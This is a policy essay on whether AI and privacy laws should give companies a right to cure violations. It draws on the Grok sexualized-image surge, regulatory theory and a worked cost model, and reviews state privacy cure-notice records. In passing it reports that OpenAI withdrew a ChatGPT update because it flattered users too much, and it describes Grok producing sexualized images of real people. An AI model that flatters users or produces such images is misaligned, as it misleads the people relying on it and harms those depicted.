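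Ofcom, the British communications regulator, had more success with a deadline. On January 5 it demanded an explanation from X by January 9, and X replied in time, according to RTTNews' *UK's Ofcom Launches Probe Into X Over Online Safety Concerns*. X also introduced its first restriction just as the deadline expired. Ofcom's demand may well have contributed, but X faced pressure from several governments and much bad publicity that same week, so it's hard to credit the restriction to any one of them.

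Ofcom then moved quickly to open a formal investigation, on January 12, but reaching a decision has taken much longer. In February Ofcom (2026) explained that such investigations typically take months, and that British law did not let it investigate illegal images made with the standalone Grok service. So it could not act against the part of the product that X's restrictions had left open. Ofcom staff also tested Grok on X from their own accounts in February and March, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation.

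By mid-October Ofcom had not issued even a provisional finding, which X would have the right to answer before a final decision. Ofcom could ask a court for an interim order sooner, but this takes almost as much evidence as a full order, according to *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter from Ofcom's head of online safety to a parliamentary committee.

One part of the British case did resemble notice-and-cure. While investigating, Ofcom discovered that X sometimes showed pornography to users who had not proved their age. This problem had little to do with Grok. According to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), X made changes as soon as Ofcom raised the problem, and Ofcom set that part of the case aside without a finding. X could fix this problem completely by changing its settings, unlike the spread of the Grok images.

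The European Commission opened its investigation on January 26 and had not decided by December 3, the week an EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect. French investigators searched X's Paris offices on February 3 as part of a wider case, and Musk ignored a summons to a hearing in April. British and Irish data protection authorities opened their own investigations in February. Canada's privacy commissioner found in June that Grok had violated Canadian privacy law.

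Bloomberg's *Grok’s Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026) reported on January 19 that Grok had kept running in the United States with little government interference. California's attorney general had begun investigating by then. On January 23, attorneys general from 35 states called on the company to stop. Baltimore sued in March, and Oregon and Virginia sued on November 23. *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images* (Barmann, 2026) noted that California had not given an update on its investigation since January.

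Both states relied on consumer protection law, as Texas did in its case against OpenAI. They accuse the company of telling the public that its products were safe while advertising a "spicy mode". Virginia wants $2,500 for each willful violation, and both states want better safeguards.

These lawsuits came after ten months, far longer than any cure period, even though regulators knew about the harm within days. Most of the regulators needed many months to act, unlike the attorney general's office in the shoe shop example.

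### What the daily rate means for a cure period

The Center's 3 million images over 11 days come to about 273,000 a day. Two other estimates give lower rates. The count by Conger and colleagues works out at about 200,000 a day. Harrison Dupré's timeline also includes an analysis by the researcher Genevieve Oh, who counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive images an hour on January 5–6, or 161,000 a day. If each rate had stayed constant, the totals would have been:

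| Estimate | Per day | 7 days | 30 days | 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 273,000 | 1.9 million | 8.2 million | 16.4 million |
| Conger and colleagues | 200,000 | 1.4 million | 6.0 million | 12.0 million |
| Oh | 161,000 | 1.1 million | 4.8 million | 9.6 million |

The 30- and 60-day totals are almost certainly too high for X, because the rate was not constant. Grok posted 311,762 images of any kind in the nine days before December 31 and about 14 times as many in the next nine. The increase depended on a new feature, a famous person's joke and people copying each other, and that kind of interest usually fades. X itself also reduced the number of images on January 8 or 9. But these estimates exclude images that people made privately in the app or on the website, so nobody knows the full total.

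Fading interest could have greatly reduced the number of images, even if X had done nothing. Suppose Grok had made 273,000 sexualized images a day for 11 days, and the daily number had then halved every week. By a rough calculation, it would have made about 5.7 million by day 60, compared with 16.4 million at a constant rate. Just over half of the 5.7 million would have appeared in the first 11 days, and by day 60 the daily number would have fallen to less than 1% of its starting level.

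So the case against a 60-day wait does not depend on the 16.4 million figure. If the harm continues at full speed, the wait allows a huge amount of it, and if the harm fades by itself, almost nothing is left to stop by the time the attorney general can sue. In either case, a court order would have been most useful in the first week or so.

### Four time profiles of harm

The Grok images were an example of a burst, in which most of the harm happens within days or weeks of a change to the product. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update because it flattered users too much, a problem that also lasted days. Speed matters most for bursts, but regulators will have to deal with other kinds of harm too.

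Harm probably builds up slowly more often, a little each day, with no sudden change for anyone to notice. In January 2026, Google and Character.AI, a company whose users chat with AI characters, agreed to settle lawsuits by several families. Megan Garcia filed one of them after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in February 2024. According to her complaint, Setzer began using the service in April 2023, gradually withdrew from ordinary life and came to depend on one of its characters. Because the companies settled, no court decided whether the chatbot caused his death. But if the complaint is right, the harm developed over ten months in private conversations, with no public flood of images to alert a regulator.

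Biased decisions can accumulate in the same way. Suppose a lender's software wrongly rejects 20 applicants a day, and nobody discovers the pattern for two years. By then the software has rejected 14,600 people. A 60-day cure period could add up to 1,200 more, an increase of about 8%. Finding the problem six months earlier would have spared about 3,650 people, roughly three times as many. A cure period might even help if the lender fixes its software faster than a court would have ordered it to.

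Some harm happens all at once and can't be undone. In November 2026, 42 attorneys general opposed Character.AI's plan to sell its platform together with the private chats of more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The company had scheduled the auction for December 1, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026). The harm would come from the sale of data, not from anything the chatbot tells its users. But people often confide in chatbots, and a later promise can't make their conversations private again once a buyer has copied them.

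California announced its objection on November 24, one week before the auction. If the only available law had required a 60-day notice, the states could not have gone to court until nearly two months after the sale. Even a 10-day cure period would have ended too late. Regulators need to be able to act before harms like this one occur.

In other cases the harm has gone on for some time before anyone finds it. In October 2026, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament (*Targeted and Ignored*, 2026). They found 50 members, 46 of them women, depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography. Only eight had manipulated images online at the time. Another 22 appeared on pages that linked to a "nudifying" app next to their biography or official portrait, and for 26 the search results still listed websites that had since gone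 offline. The count of 50 is therefore a better measure of exposure to this kind of abuse than of finished images.

European rules generally depend on victims to find and report such images, so the pages can stay up for as long as the victim doesn't know about them. Many of the sites are also small and based abroad, so a cure notice to their owners might achieve little. Shultz and colleagues recommend that regulators search for the images on their own initiative. If an image would otherwise be online for a year before anyone complains, such a search would help the victim more than shortening the cure period by 30 days.

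## Why give companies a chance to cure, and what does it do to their incentives?

A right to cure protects companies that break a new law by mistake, and it saves a small enforcement office from taking every mistake to court. But it can also make waiting for a notice cheaper than preventing the violation. The right does the most good where companies don't yet know their duties and a late fix repairs the harm, and the most damage where they know the rules and the harm is permanent.

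### The case for a right to cure

The most common argument for a chance to cure is that companies deserve fair warning. Bryan Leach, who runs the Denver shopping app Ibotta, thinks companies should be able to fix a deficiency they might not know about before they face a fine, according to KUNC's *Colorado's AI compromise would drop requirement that companies explain how their technology works* (2026). Leach liked the Colorado bill overall but objected to the sunset on its right to cure. Adam Burrows of the venture capital firm Range Ventures also objected to the sunset, according to Colorado Politics' *Colorado lawmakers advance rewrite of 2024 law to regulate artificial intelligence* (2026). He argued that a start-up founded two years from now may not know which disclosures apply to it and should have the same right to cure as any other business.

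This argument is stronger when the rules are vague. When Musk's company xAI sued Colorado in April 2026 over the earlier AI law, its lawyers called the law "unconstitutionally vague" because it left key terms undefined. The lawsuit was not about cure periods, but if a company can't tell from a statute what it has to do, a notice that identifies the violation may be the first clear instruction it gets.

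Supporters also want to protect small firms, which can rarely afford a compliance department. The US Justice Department, which joined xAI's lawsuit, complained that the old law's paperwork would burden small businesses and start-ups most. That is a good reason to give a ten-person company time to cure, but the Texas and Colorado laws give the largest AI developers the same 60 days. A legislature mainly worried about start-ups could limit the right to cure to smaller companies.

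A cure period also leaves room for negotiation. Bayer (2025) suggests that Texas and the company use the 60 days for mediation, in which a neutral expert helps them clear up technical misunderstandings and agree on a fix. The talks could begin within days, stay confidential and cost both sides less than a lawsuit. The savings matter to an office as thinly staffed as Colorado's. Bayer is a professional mediator and would presumably benefit from the proposal, but he warns that private settlements must not hide systemic harms.

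Robert Rodriguez, the Colorado senator who wrote the earlier law and co-sponsored its replacement, accepted a right to cure but insisted that it expire after three years, the only change he requested. "It's not an eternal get-out-of-jail-free card," he said in a Colorado Sun article republished by KUNC. The expiry makes sense if companies mainly need time to learn a new law, but it doesn't help Burrows's start-up, which will be new after the right to cure has expired.

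### Persuade first, escalate later

The best-known theory behind this approach is responsive regulation, in which a regulator starts with persuasion and becomes tougher only if the company doesn't cooperate. Ayres and Braithwaite draw it as a pyramid in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). Most cases stay at the bottom, where an inspector talks to the company. If that fails, the regulator sends a warning letter, then seeks a civil penalty, then prosecutes, then suspends the company's licence and finally revokes it.

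Ayres and Braithwaite give several reasons for starting with persuasion. Persuasion takes few resources, whereas mine inspectors who prefer to punish will spend more time in court than in mines. Punishment also insults managers who were trying to obey the law, and they may stop cooperating. In industries where technology changes quickly, detailed rules go out of date, so regulators have to rely heavily on persuasion anyway. This last reason fits AI well, though Ayres and Braithwaite were not writing about AI.

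Friendly inspectors also learn more. Braithwaite saw mine safety directors take inspectors aside to show them a danger that head office had refused to pay to fix. An engineer at an AI company might be similarly frank about a faulty filter if the likely result were a correction rather than a $20 million penalty.

However, persuasion works only if companies believe that something worse will follow if they don't comply. Ayres and Braithwaite cite an estimate by Chester Bowles, who helped run US price controls during the Second World War. Bowles thought that 20% of firms would obey any rule, 5% would try to evade it, and the other 75% would obey if the threat to punish the dishonest 5% was credible. These numbers come from one official's experience, not a survey, but they illustrate why the theory has regulators start with persuasion and move to tough penalties if it fails.

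On this view, the regulator does best by playing tit for tat. It cooperates until the company cheats, punishes cheating promptly, and forgives the company once it complies again. Without the threat of escalation, a company gains by delaying, because it postpones the cost of compliance and may negotiate that cost down.

Mandatory cure follows only part of this advice. It puts a warning before a penalty, but it also prevents the regulator from responding promptly to a company that cheated from the start. Texas gives even repeat violators a fresh 60 days, so earlier violations don't affect a company's right to cure. *Responsive regulation*, Braithwaite's later summary of the theory, describes starting with mild measures as a presumption that still leaves regulators a flexible choice of strategies. Colorado's rule is closer to that because it makes exceptions for knowing and repeated violations.

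The 1992 book supports its theory mostly with interviews with executives and observation of inspections. It also compares 96 Australian regulators and identifies a group that had enormous powers but hardly ever used them. However, the data could not show whether those agencies achieved their goals better than the others.

### The deterrence objection

Deterrence theory starts from a less trusting view of companies. As Gunningham (2023) summarizes it, profit-seeking firms take costly steps to comply only when the law specifically requires it and they expect regulators to catch and harshly penalize violations. The economic version goes back to Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968). In his approach, a firm compares the cost of complying with the expected penalty, which is the penalty's size multiplied by the chance of having to pay it.

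A right to cure reduces the chance of a penalty, and mandatory cure reduces it to zero for any firm that fixes the violation in time. Economists have therefore tended to see little use for warnings. In *The Role of Warnings in Regulation*, Nyborg and Telle (2003) ask why anyone would comply before receiving a warning. They note that a leading survey of law enforcement economics, by Polinsky and Shavell, does not mention warnings.

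### A worked example

Suppose a company about to release a chatbot is deciding whether to spend $1 million on safeguards that would prevent any violation. Without them, there is a 20% chance that the chatbot will break the law. The attorney general detects half of all violations. A detected violation costs the company $0.5 million to fix, plus a $20 million penalty if the law gives it no chance to cure.

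The chance that the company violates the law and gets caught is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Without a right to cure, skipping the safeguards costs 0.1 × $20.5 million = $2.05 million on average. That is more than the $1 million the safeguards cost, so the company buys them. With mandatory cure, the company pays only for the fix, so skipping the safeguards costs 0.1 × $0.5 million = $0.05 million on average. The company saves $0.95 million on average by waiting to see whether it gets a notice.

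Under discretionary cure, let g be the probability that the attorney general grants a cure period. The company then pays the penalty only with probability 1 − g:

expected cost of skipping = 0.1 × ($0.5m + (1 − g) × $20m) = $2.05m − $2m × g

This exceeds $1 million as long as g is below 0.525. So the attorney general can offer a cure in about half of all cases without changing the company's decision:

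| Chance of a cure period | Expected cost of skipping safeguards | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $2.05m | Buys safeguards |
| 25% | $1.55m | Buys safeguards |
| 50% | $1.05m | Buys safeguards, but only just |
| 75% | $0.55m | Waits |
| 100% (mandatory cure) | $0.05m | Waits |

Larger penalties help under discretionary cure. With a $40 million penalty, the attorney general could grant cures in up to 76% of cases and still deter companies from skipping the safeguards. Under mandatory cure, the size of the penalty makes no difference, because a company that cures never pays it. Better detection barely helps either, because skipping the safeguards would cost a company only $0.1 million even if the attorney general caught every violation.

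Waiting is sometimes better for the public. If a violation would do $1 million of harm and has a 20% chance of happening, the expected harm is $200,000, so spending $1 million to prevent it would be wasteful. The safeguards are worth buying only if a violation would do at least about $5 million of harm that a later fix would not undo. A bank's late explanation of a rejected loan will usually do less harm than that, while millions of sexualized images of real people would almost certainly do more.

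### What the example leaves out

The company in the example cares only about the fix and the penalty, but a real company has other things to lose, including its reputation. Executives whose companies had been through scandals told Braithwaite and a colleague that they valued a good name for its own sake, even when the scandal had not hurt profits. Under mandatory cure, safeguards would be the cheaper choice only if a detected violation cost the company more than $9.5 million in lost customers and goodwill. If the public would notice every violation without the regulator's help, as it did with Grok, the threshold would fall to about $4.75 million. Reputation is a weaker deterrent if the notice stays confidential or the executives don't mind the publicity.

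Private lawsuits affect the company's calculation the same way state penalties do, because the company loses the same amount whether it pays victims or the state. Neither AI law lets victims sue under it, according to Nixon Peabody's *Colorado legislature passes bill to repeal and replace the Colorado AI Act* (2026) and Bayer's article on Texas. Victims may still be able to sue under other law, as families did in the Character.AI cases, and curing a violation does not end such a lawsuit. But people who each suffer a small loss, or who never learn that software rejected them, are unlikely to go to court.

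The company is also less likely to escape a penalty if the state can sue under another statute. Suppose Texas could bring a consumer protection case over half of the violations it detects, with the same $20 million at stake. Mandatory cure under the AI act would then protect the company only half the time, and skipping the safeguards would cost $1.05 million, just enough to change its decision. A company that makes no public promises about safety could still do better by waiting.

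Penalties for a relapse are of limited help because they make a company careful only after its first notice, which is too late to prevent a burst of harm. Suppose the law allowed each company only one cure, and the company in the example faced the same choice in two successive years. It could skip the safeguards in the first year and buy them in the second only if it had received a notice. Over the two years this would cost $0.195 million on average, compared with $2 million for buying safeguards in both years.

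Colorado's exception for knowing violations may not apply to this company either. The company knew it was taking a risk but did not know its chatbot would break the law. Whether that counts as a knowing violation could depend on what its engineers found before the release and whether they wrote it down.

### Companies that don't know the law

Honest ignorance is a more serious problem for the deterrence objection. A company that has never heard of a duty doesn't compare costs, so the threat of a penalty can't influence it. In *Optimal Warning Strategies*, Mungan (2013) models people who know that an act is illegal and people who don't. A fine deters the first group. Fining the second group teaches them the law, but a warning would do that too, and Mungan assumes that people who feel unfairly punished lose trust in the authorities.

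The best policy in the model depends on how many people are uninformed:

- If most people are uninformed, the authorities should warn every first-time offender.
- If hardly anyone is, they should fine every offender.
- In between, they should warn some first-time offenders and fine the rest, even if they can't tell who knew the law.

The middle policy is a form of discretionary cure, where g is the share of offenders who get a warning. Mungan adds that knowledge of a law tends to spread as it ages, which reduces the need for warnings. This supports Rodriguez's sunset. New companies will always be less informed than old ones, as Burrows said, but a government can also inform them by publishing guidance, which weakens deterrence less than a permanent right to cure does.

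Mungan's reasoning supports a cure period for Colorado's new disclosure duties much better than for the Texas prohibitions. His article gives murder as an example of an offence nobody needs to be warned about. Similarly, few companies need a warning to know that they may not build software for producing child sexual abuse material, which is one of the things Texas prohibits.

### When warnings keep a regulator in control

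Nyborg and Telle found a different reason to send warnings that applies even when every company knows the law. They noticed that Norway's pollution authority gave violators a second chance almost every time and hardly ever imposed severe sanctions, yet its warning letters seemed to be enough in most cases.

They attribute this to the cost of prosecution. A regulator can properly prosecute a few firms that break the law, but when many do, it has less to spend on each case. Penalties then fall until breaking the law is cheaper than obeying it, and other firms notice and stop complying too.

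In one numerical example, 1,000 firms each pay $20,000 a year to comply. The regulator has $100,000 for prosecutions, and every dollar it spends on a case produces a $2 penalty. With 10 violators, it can spend $10,000 on each, which produces a penalty of $20,000, equal to the cost of complying. With 11 violators, the penalty falls below that cost, and the next year every firm breaks the law. Restoring compliance would then take a budget of more than $10 million.

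Firms also make mistakes. If each firm that tries to comply has a 0.8% chance of failing, about eight will violate the law in a typical year, but in 18% of years more than ten will, so the regulator will probably lose control within a few years. If it sends warnings first, it has to prosecute only the firms that make a mistake twice in the same year, and the chance of having more than ten of those is practically zero.

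The firms in this model don't exploit the second chance because waiting costs them more than complying on time. The regulator inspects every firm every year, and a firm that complies late pays the full $20,000 plus the cost of proving compliance. The chatbot company, by contrast, is caught only one time in ten, and its late fix costs half as much as the safeguards. Nyborg and Telle acknowledge that warnings may be less useful where detection is the main problem.

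Colorado's AI law has some of the features of their model. It covers many employers, lenders and landlords, some of whom will make honest mistakes, and the state can bring few prosecutions. But the enforcing office has too little staff time to inspect them all every year, so some may wait for a notice before they comply. The Texas act fits the model poorly because most of its prohibitions require intent and so don't cover honest mistakes.

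### Warnings compared with fines

The most relevant evidence comes from environmental regulation, where regulators have measured violations for decades. *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) studied 217 large pulp and paper mills in the United States from 1988 to 1996. The mills had to report their water pollution every month, so Shimshack and Ward could compare violations before and after regulators acted.

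In the year after a fine, the violation rate across the whole state fell by about two-thirds. Other mills improved almost as much as the fined mill, apparently because they learned that the regulator was willing to fine. The fines averaged $48,000, or only about $24,000 excluding the largest, which was $600,000. Formal measures without a fine, such as administrative orders and notices of non-compliance, had no detectable effect.

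This is fairly strong evidence that fines deter, but weaker evidence that warnings don't. The study included only 24 fines and 44 formal measures without a fine, so it could have missed a modest effect of the measures without fines. It did not count informal letters and phone calls. Shimshack and Ward also mention earlier studies in which inspections and enforcement improved compliance, one of which included non-monetary measures. Those studies did not examine fines, so they can't show whether fines work better than other measures.

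Most Norwegian firms complied after a warning letter, but that does not show how many would have complied earlier if the first violation had led to a fine. The mill study measured how penalties affect other firms, and mandatory cure is likely to do the most damage there. If every company that receives a notice cures in time, the state never imposes a penalty, and other companies have no example to learn from.

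Ayres and Braithwaite have a different complaint about fines. They think the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration destroyed cooperation without deterring anyone by constantly imposing petty fines with no severe penalty to back them up. They base this on case studies of the agency and don't estimate the effect on injuries. The mills responded strongly to fines that were also mostly small, though these were rare and punished actual pollution, not paperwork errors.

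Reviews of the wider research partly support both theories. *The effectiveness of environmental monitoring and enforcement* (Gray and Shimshack, 2011) concludes that enforcement reduces both violations and pollution. Shimshack's later survey, *Environmental enforcement and compliance*, also draws on tax and safety research. It too finds important deterrent effects, but concludes that deterrence can't explain all of the compliance researchers observe. Some firms comply even when it isn't profitable, as Braithwaite found in nursing homes that made expensive improvements even where the state never prosecuted.

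The two-thirds figure should not be applied directly to AI companies. A paper mill's permit sets a numerical limit, and the mill reports each month whether it stayed below that limit. An AI company often has no such limit and may not have to report its failures, so regulators will miss more violations and a fine may deter less. A $48,000 fine would also be too small to matter to a large AI developer. But only a few such developers exist and they watch each other closely, so if one received a large penalty, the others' lawyers would probably hear about it within a day.

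## What have cure notices and warning letters achieved in privacy and consumer protection?

Most companies that received a cure notice from a state privacy regulator changed their websites, often quickly, and the regulators rarely had to take formal action. In California, at least 75% of the companies that received notices in the first year fixed the alleged violations within 30 days. But most of the defects were missing text or broken links that anyone could find by reading a website. The published figures don't show how many people were affected before the notices went out. For harder problems, such as apps that may harm children, Connecticut relied more on investigations than on notices.

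### How many companies complied?

Figures or letters are public for four states' privacy laws:

| State | Period | Notices or cases | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | July 2020 – July 2021 | Total not announced | 75% fixed within 30 days; the rest still had time or were under investigation |
| Connecticut | July 2023 – July 2025 | Over two dozen notices about privacy notices | Nearly all companies took prompt steps; one paid $85,000 |
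| Oregon | July 2024 – July 2025 | 38 cases opened and closed | Most companies made changes quickly, at least in the first six months |
| New Jersey | March – November 2025 | 10 letters | All resolved without further action |

Only California measured compliance against a deadline. Mintz's *California AG Releases Important CCPA Enforcement Information* (2021), a law firm's summary, reports that Attorney General Rob Bonta announced the 75% figure in July 2021, a year after enforcement began. The final share may have been higher, because some of the other companies still had days left to comply. But Bonta gave no total, so 75% could mean 15 companies out of 20 or 150 out of 200. His office also published 27 examples of fixes, but they carry no dates, according to IAPP's *Top 10 takeaways from the California AG's CCPA enforcement case examples*, so outsiders can't work out how long each fix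 took.

The Oregon Department of Justice's *Enforcement Report* (2025) on the first six months of Oregon's privacy law counts 21 "cure letter matters" that the department opened and closed. In some of these, the department sent letters requesting information, so a closed matter was not necessarily a cured violation. The department also sent "light" letters to 20 data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal data, asking them to cover Oregon's law in their privacy notices. It did not identify specific defects in those letters.

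The department had closed 38 cases by July 2025, according to its *Enforcement Report* (2025) on the full first year. In March 2025, it had two lawyers and two analysts working full time on privacy and data security, and a team that small could hardly have brought 38 lawsuits in a year. Oregon's record therefore supports the argument that a chance to cure saves a small office time, though the department doesn't say how many violations the companies fixed completely.

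Connecticut's legislature asked how many violations companies had cured, and Attorney General William Tong could not say. His office explained in its *Report to the General Assembly's General Law Committee* (2024), which covers the first six months, that every case had needed follow-up and some companies had made only partial fixes. Ten of its notices concerned defects in privacy policies, which should be among the easiest violations to check. A year later, in its *Updated Enforcement Report Pursuant to Connecticut Data Privacy Act* (2025), the office described nearly all recipients as "having taken steps to come into compliance", a weaker claim than saying they had cured everything.

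New Jersey's perfect record is a result of how the letters became public. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) asked the state for its cure notices and received the 10 that recipients had already resolved. Any company that ignored or was still disputing its letter would be missing from that group. The 10 letters are useful evidence of what the state complained about, but not of how often companies comply.

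### What were the notices about?

The New Jersey letters contain 37 allegations, most of them about what companies told the public:

| Alleged violation | Number of letters |
|---|---|
| Privacy notice does not adequately explain how people can exercise their rights | 9 |
| No easily found way to appeal when the company refuses a request | 8 |
| Privacy notice does not adequately list the kinds of data shared with others | 7 |
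| No clear explanation of how to opt out of the sale or processing of data | 5 |
| Six other types, cited once or twice each | 8 in total |

Only one of the 37 allegations concerned how well a company protected its data. All 10 recipients had registered as data brokers in California, which publishes a list of registered brokers. New Jersey may have used that list to choose which websites to read.

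Oregon and Connecticut found similar defects. Some companies' notices named one or two other states in their section on state rights but not Oregon, so Oregonians could conclude that they had no rights. Connecticut found broken links and wording that suggested people had to pay to make a request. In California, a dating app lacked the required opt-out link, and a car manufacturer collected details from people who signed up for test drives without telling them how it would use the information.

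A cure notice suits this kind of violation well. The regulator can identify the missing sentence, the company can add it in an afternoon, and every later visitor benefits. Some companies did more than they had to. One Connecticut company argued that it was too small for the law to apply but changed its policy anyway because it hoped to grow.

Some of the changes were small or hard to attribute to the letters. Troutman Pepper Locke compared several New Jersey recipients' privacy notices before and after the letters. One company had substantially rewritten its section on state rights and added an email address for appeals. Another had changed little and still seemed to send everyone to a single "unsubscribe" page. A third had last replaced its notice almost a year after the letter, possibly as part of a general update for many states. New Jersey treated all of these cases as resolved.

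A company can also correct its privacy notice without changing the practice that caused concern. Connecticut sent a cure notice to a large carmaker after the Mozilla Foundation, a nonprofit, reported that internet-connected cars were collecting and sharing very personal data about consumers. The carmaker quickly updated its privacy notice to clarify which data it collected from customers and which from employees, but the cars could still collect the same data. Connecticut later extended its review to other manufacturers, and those cases were still open in early 2026.

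Notices sometimes changed companies' practices. Connecticut wrote to two telehealth companies because it was concerned that they were passing health information to firms such as Meta and Google through tracking software. It then sent one of them a cure notice about how the company obtained consent. That company introduced a new consent process and assessed the risks of using its customers' health data.

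The letters had less effect on companies that didn't receive one. After three rounds of notices, Connecticut was still finding privacy notices with "glaring facial deficiencies", some of which had not been updated for years. Oregon gives people the right to a list of the specific companies that received their data. More than a year after the law took effect, many of the companies that people complained about were still handling this right incorrectly. Recipients learned about the law from their letters, but neither state named the companies that cured in its reports, so other companies had no visible example to learn from.

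### How long did violations last before the notice?

None of the four states has published an estimate of how many people a violation affected before the company received notice. The dates of the New Jersey letters give a rough idea of the delay. New Jersey's law took effect on January 15, 2025, and the state sent the 10 letters between March 24 and November 13. If the defects existed from the first day, they had lasted 68 to 302 days by the time the letters went out.

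If every recipient had then taken the full 30 days to cure, 69% of the violation's total duration would have come before the letter in the fastest case, and 91% in the slowest. A state can therefore report that every company cured in time even though most of the exposure happened before anyone contacted them.

Those months may not matter much when a company is missing a privacy notice, but they matter more to someone who asked a company to delete their data and was not helped. In Oregon's first year, 77 of the 214 complaints concerned deletion, more than any other right. If a data broker ignores a deletion request and sells the person's profile, deleting its own copy later does not recover the copies it sold.

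Finding violations through complaints also takes work. Of Oregon's 214 complaints, only 130 concerned the privacy law, and 39 of those involved companies or data that the law exempts. The remaining 91 led to the 38 closed cases. Some of the other complaints among the 91 were duplicates, some led to investigations that are still confidential, and some were about companies that turned out to be complying already.

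### What happened to companies that did not cure?

The best-known failure involved Sephora, a cosmetics retailer. The California Attorney General alleged that Sephora let other companies track its online customers in exchange for advertising and analytics, which counts as selling personal information under California law. Those companies could see what people put in their shopping baskets, including prenatal vitamins, and sometimes a customer's precise location. Sephora allegedly did not tell customers about the sales. It also ignored the Global Privacy Control, a browser setting that automatically sends websites a request not to sell the user's data.

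The state sent Sephora its notice on June 25, 2021. A month later, according to the complaint as quoted by Mintz, Sephora had not updated its privacy policy, added an opt-out link or started obeying the browser signal. Bonta announced the 75% figure on July 19, before Sephora's 30 days had ended, so Sephora was presumably among the other 25%. The company settled in August 2022 for $1.2 million and agreed to change its practices. A spokesperson told Courthouse News that Sephora had always cooperated and that its practices already complied with the law.

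Sephora was one of more than 100 companies that received notices in the same sweep, according to Byte Back (2022), a law firm's privacy blog. Its settlement was the first public enforcement action under the law, more than two years after enforcement began. Nearly all the other companies may have complied, or the state may have chosen not to pursue some that hadn't. It's hard to tell which, because Bonta's office has not published the results of the sweep.

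Connecticut's first case came even later. TicketNetwork, an online ticket marketplace, had a largely unreadable privacy notice that omitted important rights, and some of its tools for making requests didn't work. The Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Announces $85,000 Settlement with TicketNetwork* (2025) reports that the company repeatedly said it had fixed these defects when it had not. No other recipient in four rounds of notices had repeatedly made such false claims.

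| | Sephora | TicketNetwork |
|---|---|---|
| State sends notice | June 25, 2021 | November 9, 2023 |
| Cure period ends | Late July 2021 | January 8, 2024 |
| Settlement announced | August 24, 2022 | July 8, 2025 |
| Time from notice to settlement | 14 months | 20 months |
| Payment | $1.2 million | $85,000 |

The cure period took up only 7% of the time between Sephora's notice and its settlement, and 10% in TicketNetwork's case. Abolishing it would have shortened each case by at most one or two months. Most of the delay came afterwards, while the states investigated, negotiated or waited for the company to reply.

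TicketNetwork fixed its privacy notice in December 2024, 13 months after the state's letter, according to the Connecticut Attorney General's *CTDPA Enforcement Report 2025* (2026). The case is a good reason not to rely on a company's own statement that it has cured a violation. Connecticut could catch TicketNetwork's false statements because the notice was on a public website. Checking a similar statement about an AI model's behaviour would require testing the model, and the result could depend on which requests the testers tried.

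### When did Connecticut use investigations instead?

In October 2024, Connecticut's privacy law gained new rules for people under 18. They require companies to take reasonable care to avoid a heightened risk of harm to minors and restrict design features that keep minors online longer. Over the following year, the attorney general issued only two violation notices under these rules and relied mostly on requests for information because, the office said, many of the problems were complex, not visible on the surface and "not easily 'fixed'".

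The state's cure right ended in January 2025, but that alone can't explain this choice, because the office continued to send violation notices about ordinary privacy policies. The state can see whether a privacy policy is missing a link, but to decide whether an app's design keeps teenagers online for too long, it needs to know how the company built the app and what its internal tests found.

The investigations have been slow. Three popular social media companies answered early letters by listing the steps they had taken, and the attorney general concluded that they had more to do. Connecticut then persuaded its legislature to strengthen the rules. Among other changes, companies can no longer ask minors to consent to features that significantly extend their time online. The amendments took effect in July 2026, 21 months after the original rules did.

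Chatbots fall into this harder category. In April 2025, the attorney general reported sending an inquiry letter to a technology company over alleged harm to minors and addictive design. In February 2026, the office was still investigating a chatbot provider, possibly the same company, over similar allegations and had not announced any result.

### Do warning letters without a cure period work?

Connecticut also sends warning letters to companies that are slow to report data breaches. State law requires a company to tell the attorney general and the affected residents within 60 days of discovering a breach, so that people can protect themselves from identity theft. The attorney general counts the 60 days from the day the company first notices suspicious activity, while some companies prefer to count from the end of their own investigation.

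A warning letter can't cure a late breach notice. People who learn of a breach a year late have already gone that year unprotected, and the letter can only get the company to report faster next time. The letter doesn't protect the company from a penalty either. Tong's office has said that a company that reports late again after a letter may face a higher penalty, because the state may treat the second violation as willful.

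The letters have not clearly solved the problem of late reporting. The office sent dozens in 2024, when there were about 1,900 breach reports, and 63 in 2025, when there were about 1,830. We can't tell whether companies became faster, because we don't have an exact count of letters for 2024 or know how many late reports received no letter. But late reporting was still common enough in 2025 for the office to send more than one letter a week.

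The state has also begun to demand money in the worst cases:

- Nextiva, an internet phone company, told victims about a January 2020 breach in September 2023. It paid $15,000.
- Horne, a professional services firm, took more than two years to notify people and also paid $15,000.
- Omni Healthcare reported a January 2024 attack after more than 14 months. It paid $105,000, although the breach affected only 330 Connecticut residents.

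The first two settlements date from 2024 and the third from November 2025. Omni's payment was seven times as large as each of the others, which suggests that Connecticut is escalating. Three cases are too few to establish a trend, however, and it is too early to know whether other companies will respond to the larger sum.

Companies' replies to the FTC's warning letters usually stay private, but the agency could, without naming any company, publish how many recipients corrected the problem and how long they took on average. Those figures would be enough to compare warning-letter campaigns.

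### Why did states let the right to cure expire?

Legislators who set a sunset wanted to be lenient while businesses learned the rules and then expected full compliance, as the Network Advertising Initiative explained in 2023. The right has since expired in these five states, among others:

| State | Length of cure period | Right to cure ended |
|---|---|---|
| California | 30 days | January 1, 2023 |
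| Colorado | 60 days | January 1, 2025 |
| Connecticut | 60 days | January 1, 2025 |
| Oregon | 30 days | January 1, 2026 |
| New Jersey | 30 days | July 1, 2026 |

Attorneys general mostly welcomed the change. When Bonta announced the Sephora settlement, four months before California's cure right expired, he said "the kid gloves are coming off". A year earlier, while praising companies for complying, he had said the state didn't want any "gotchas". Tong said in 2025 that there was "no excuse for continued non-compliance" two years after Connecticut's law took effect. Oregon's Department of Justice was more restrained, telling businesses in its *Quarterly Enforcement Report* (2025) to expect other methods, including civil investigative demands.

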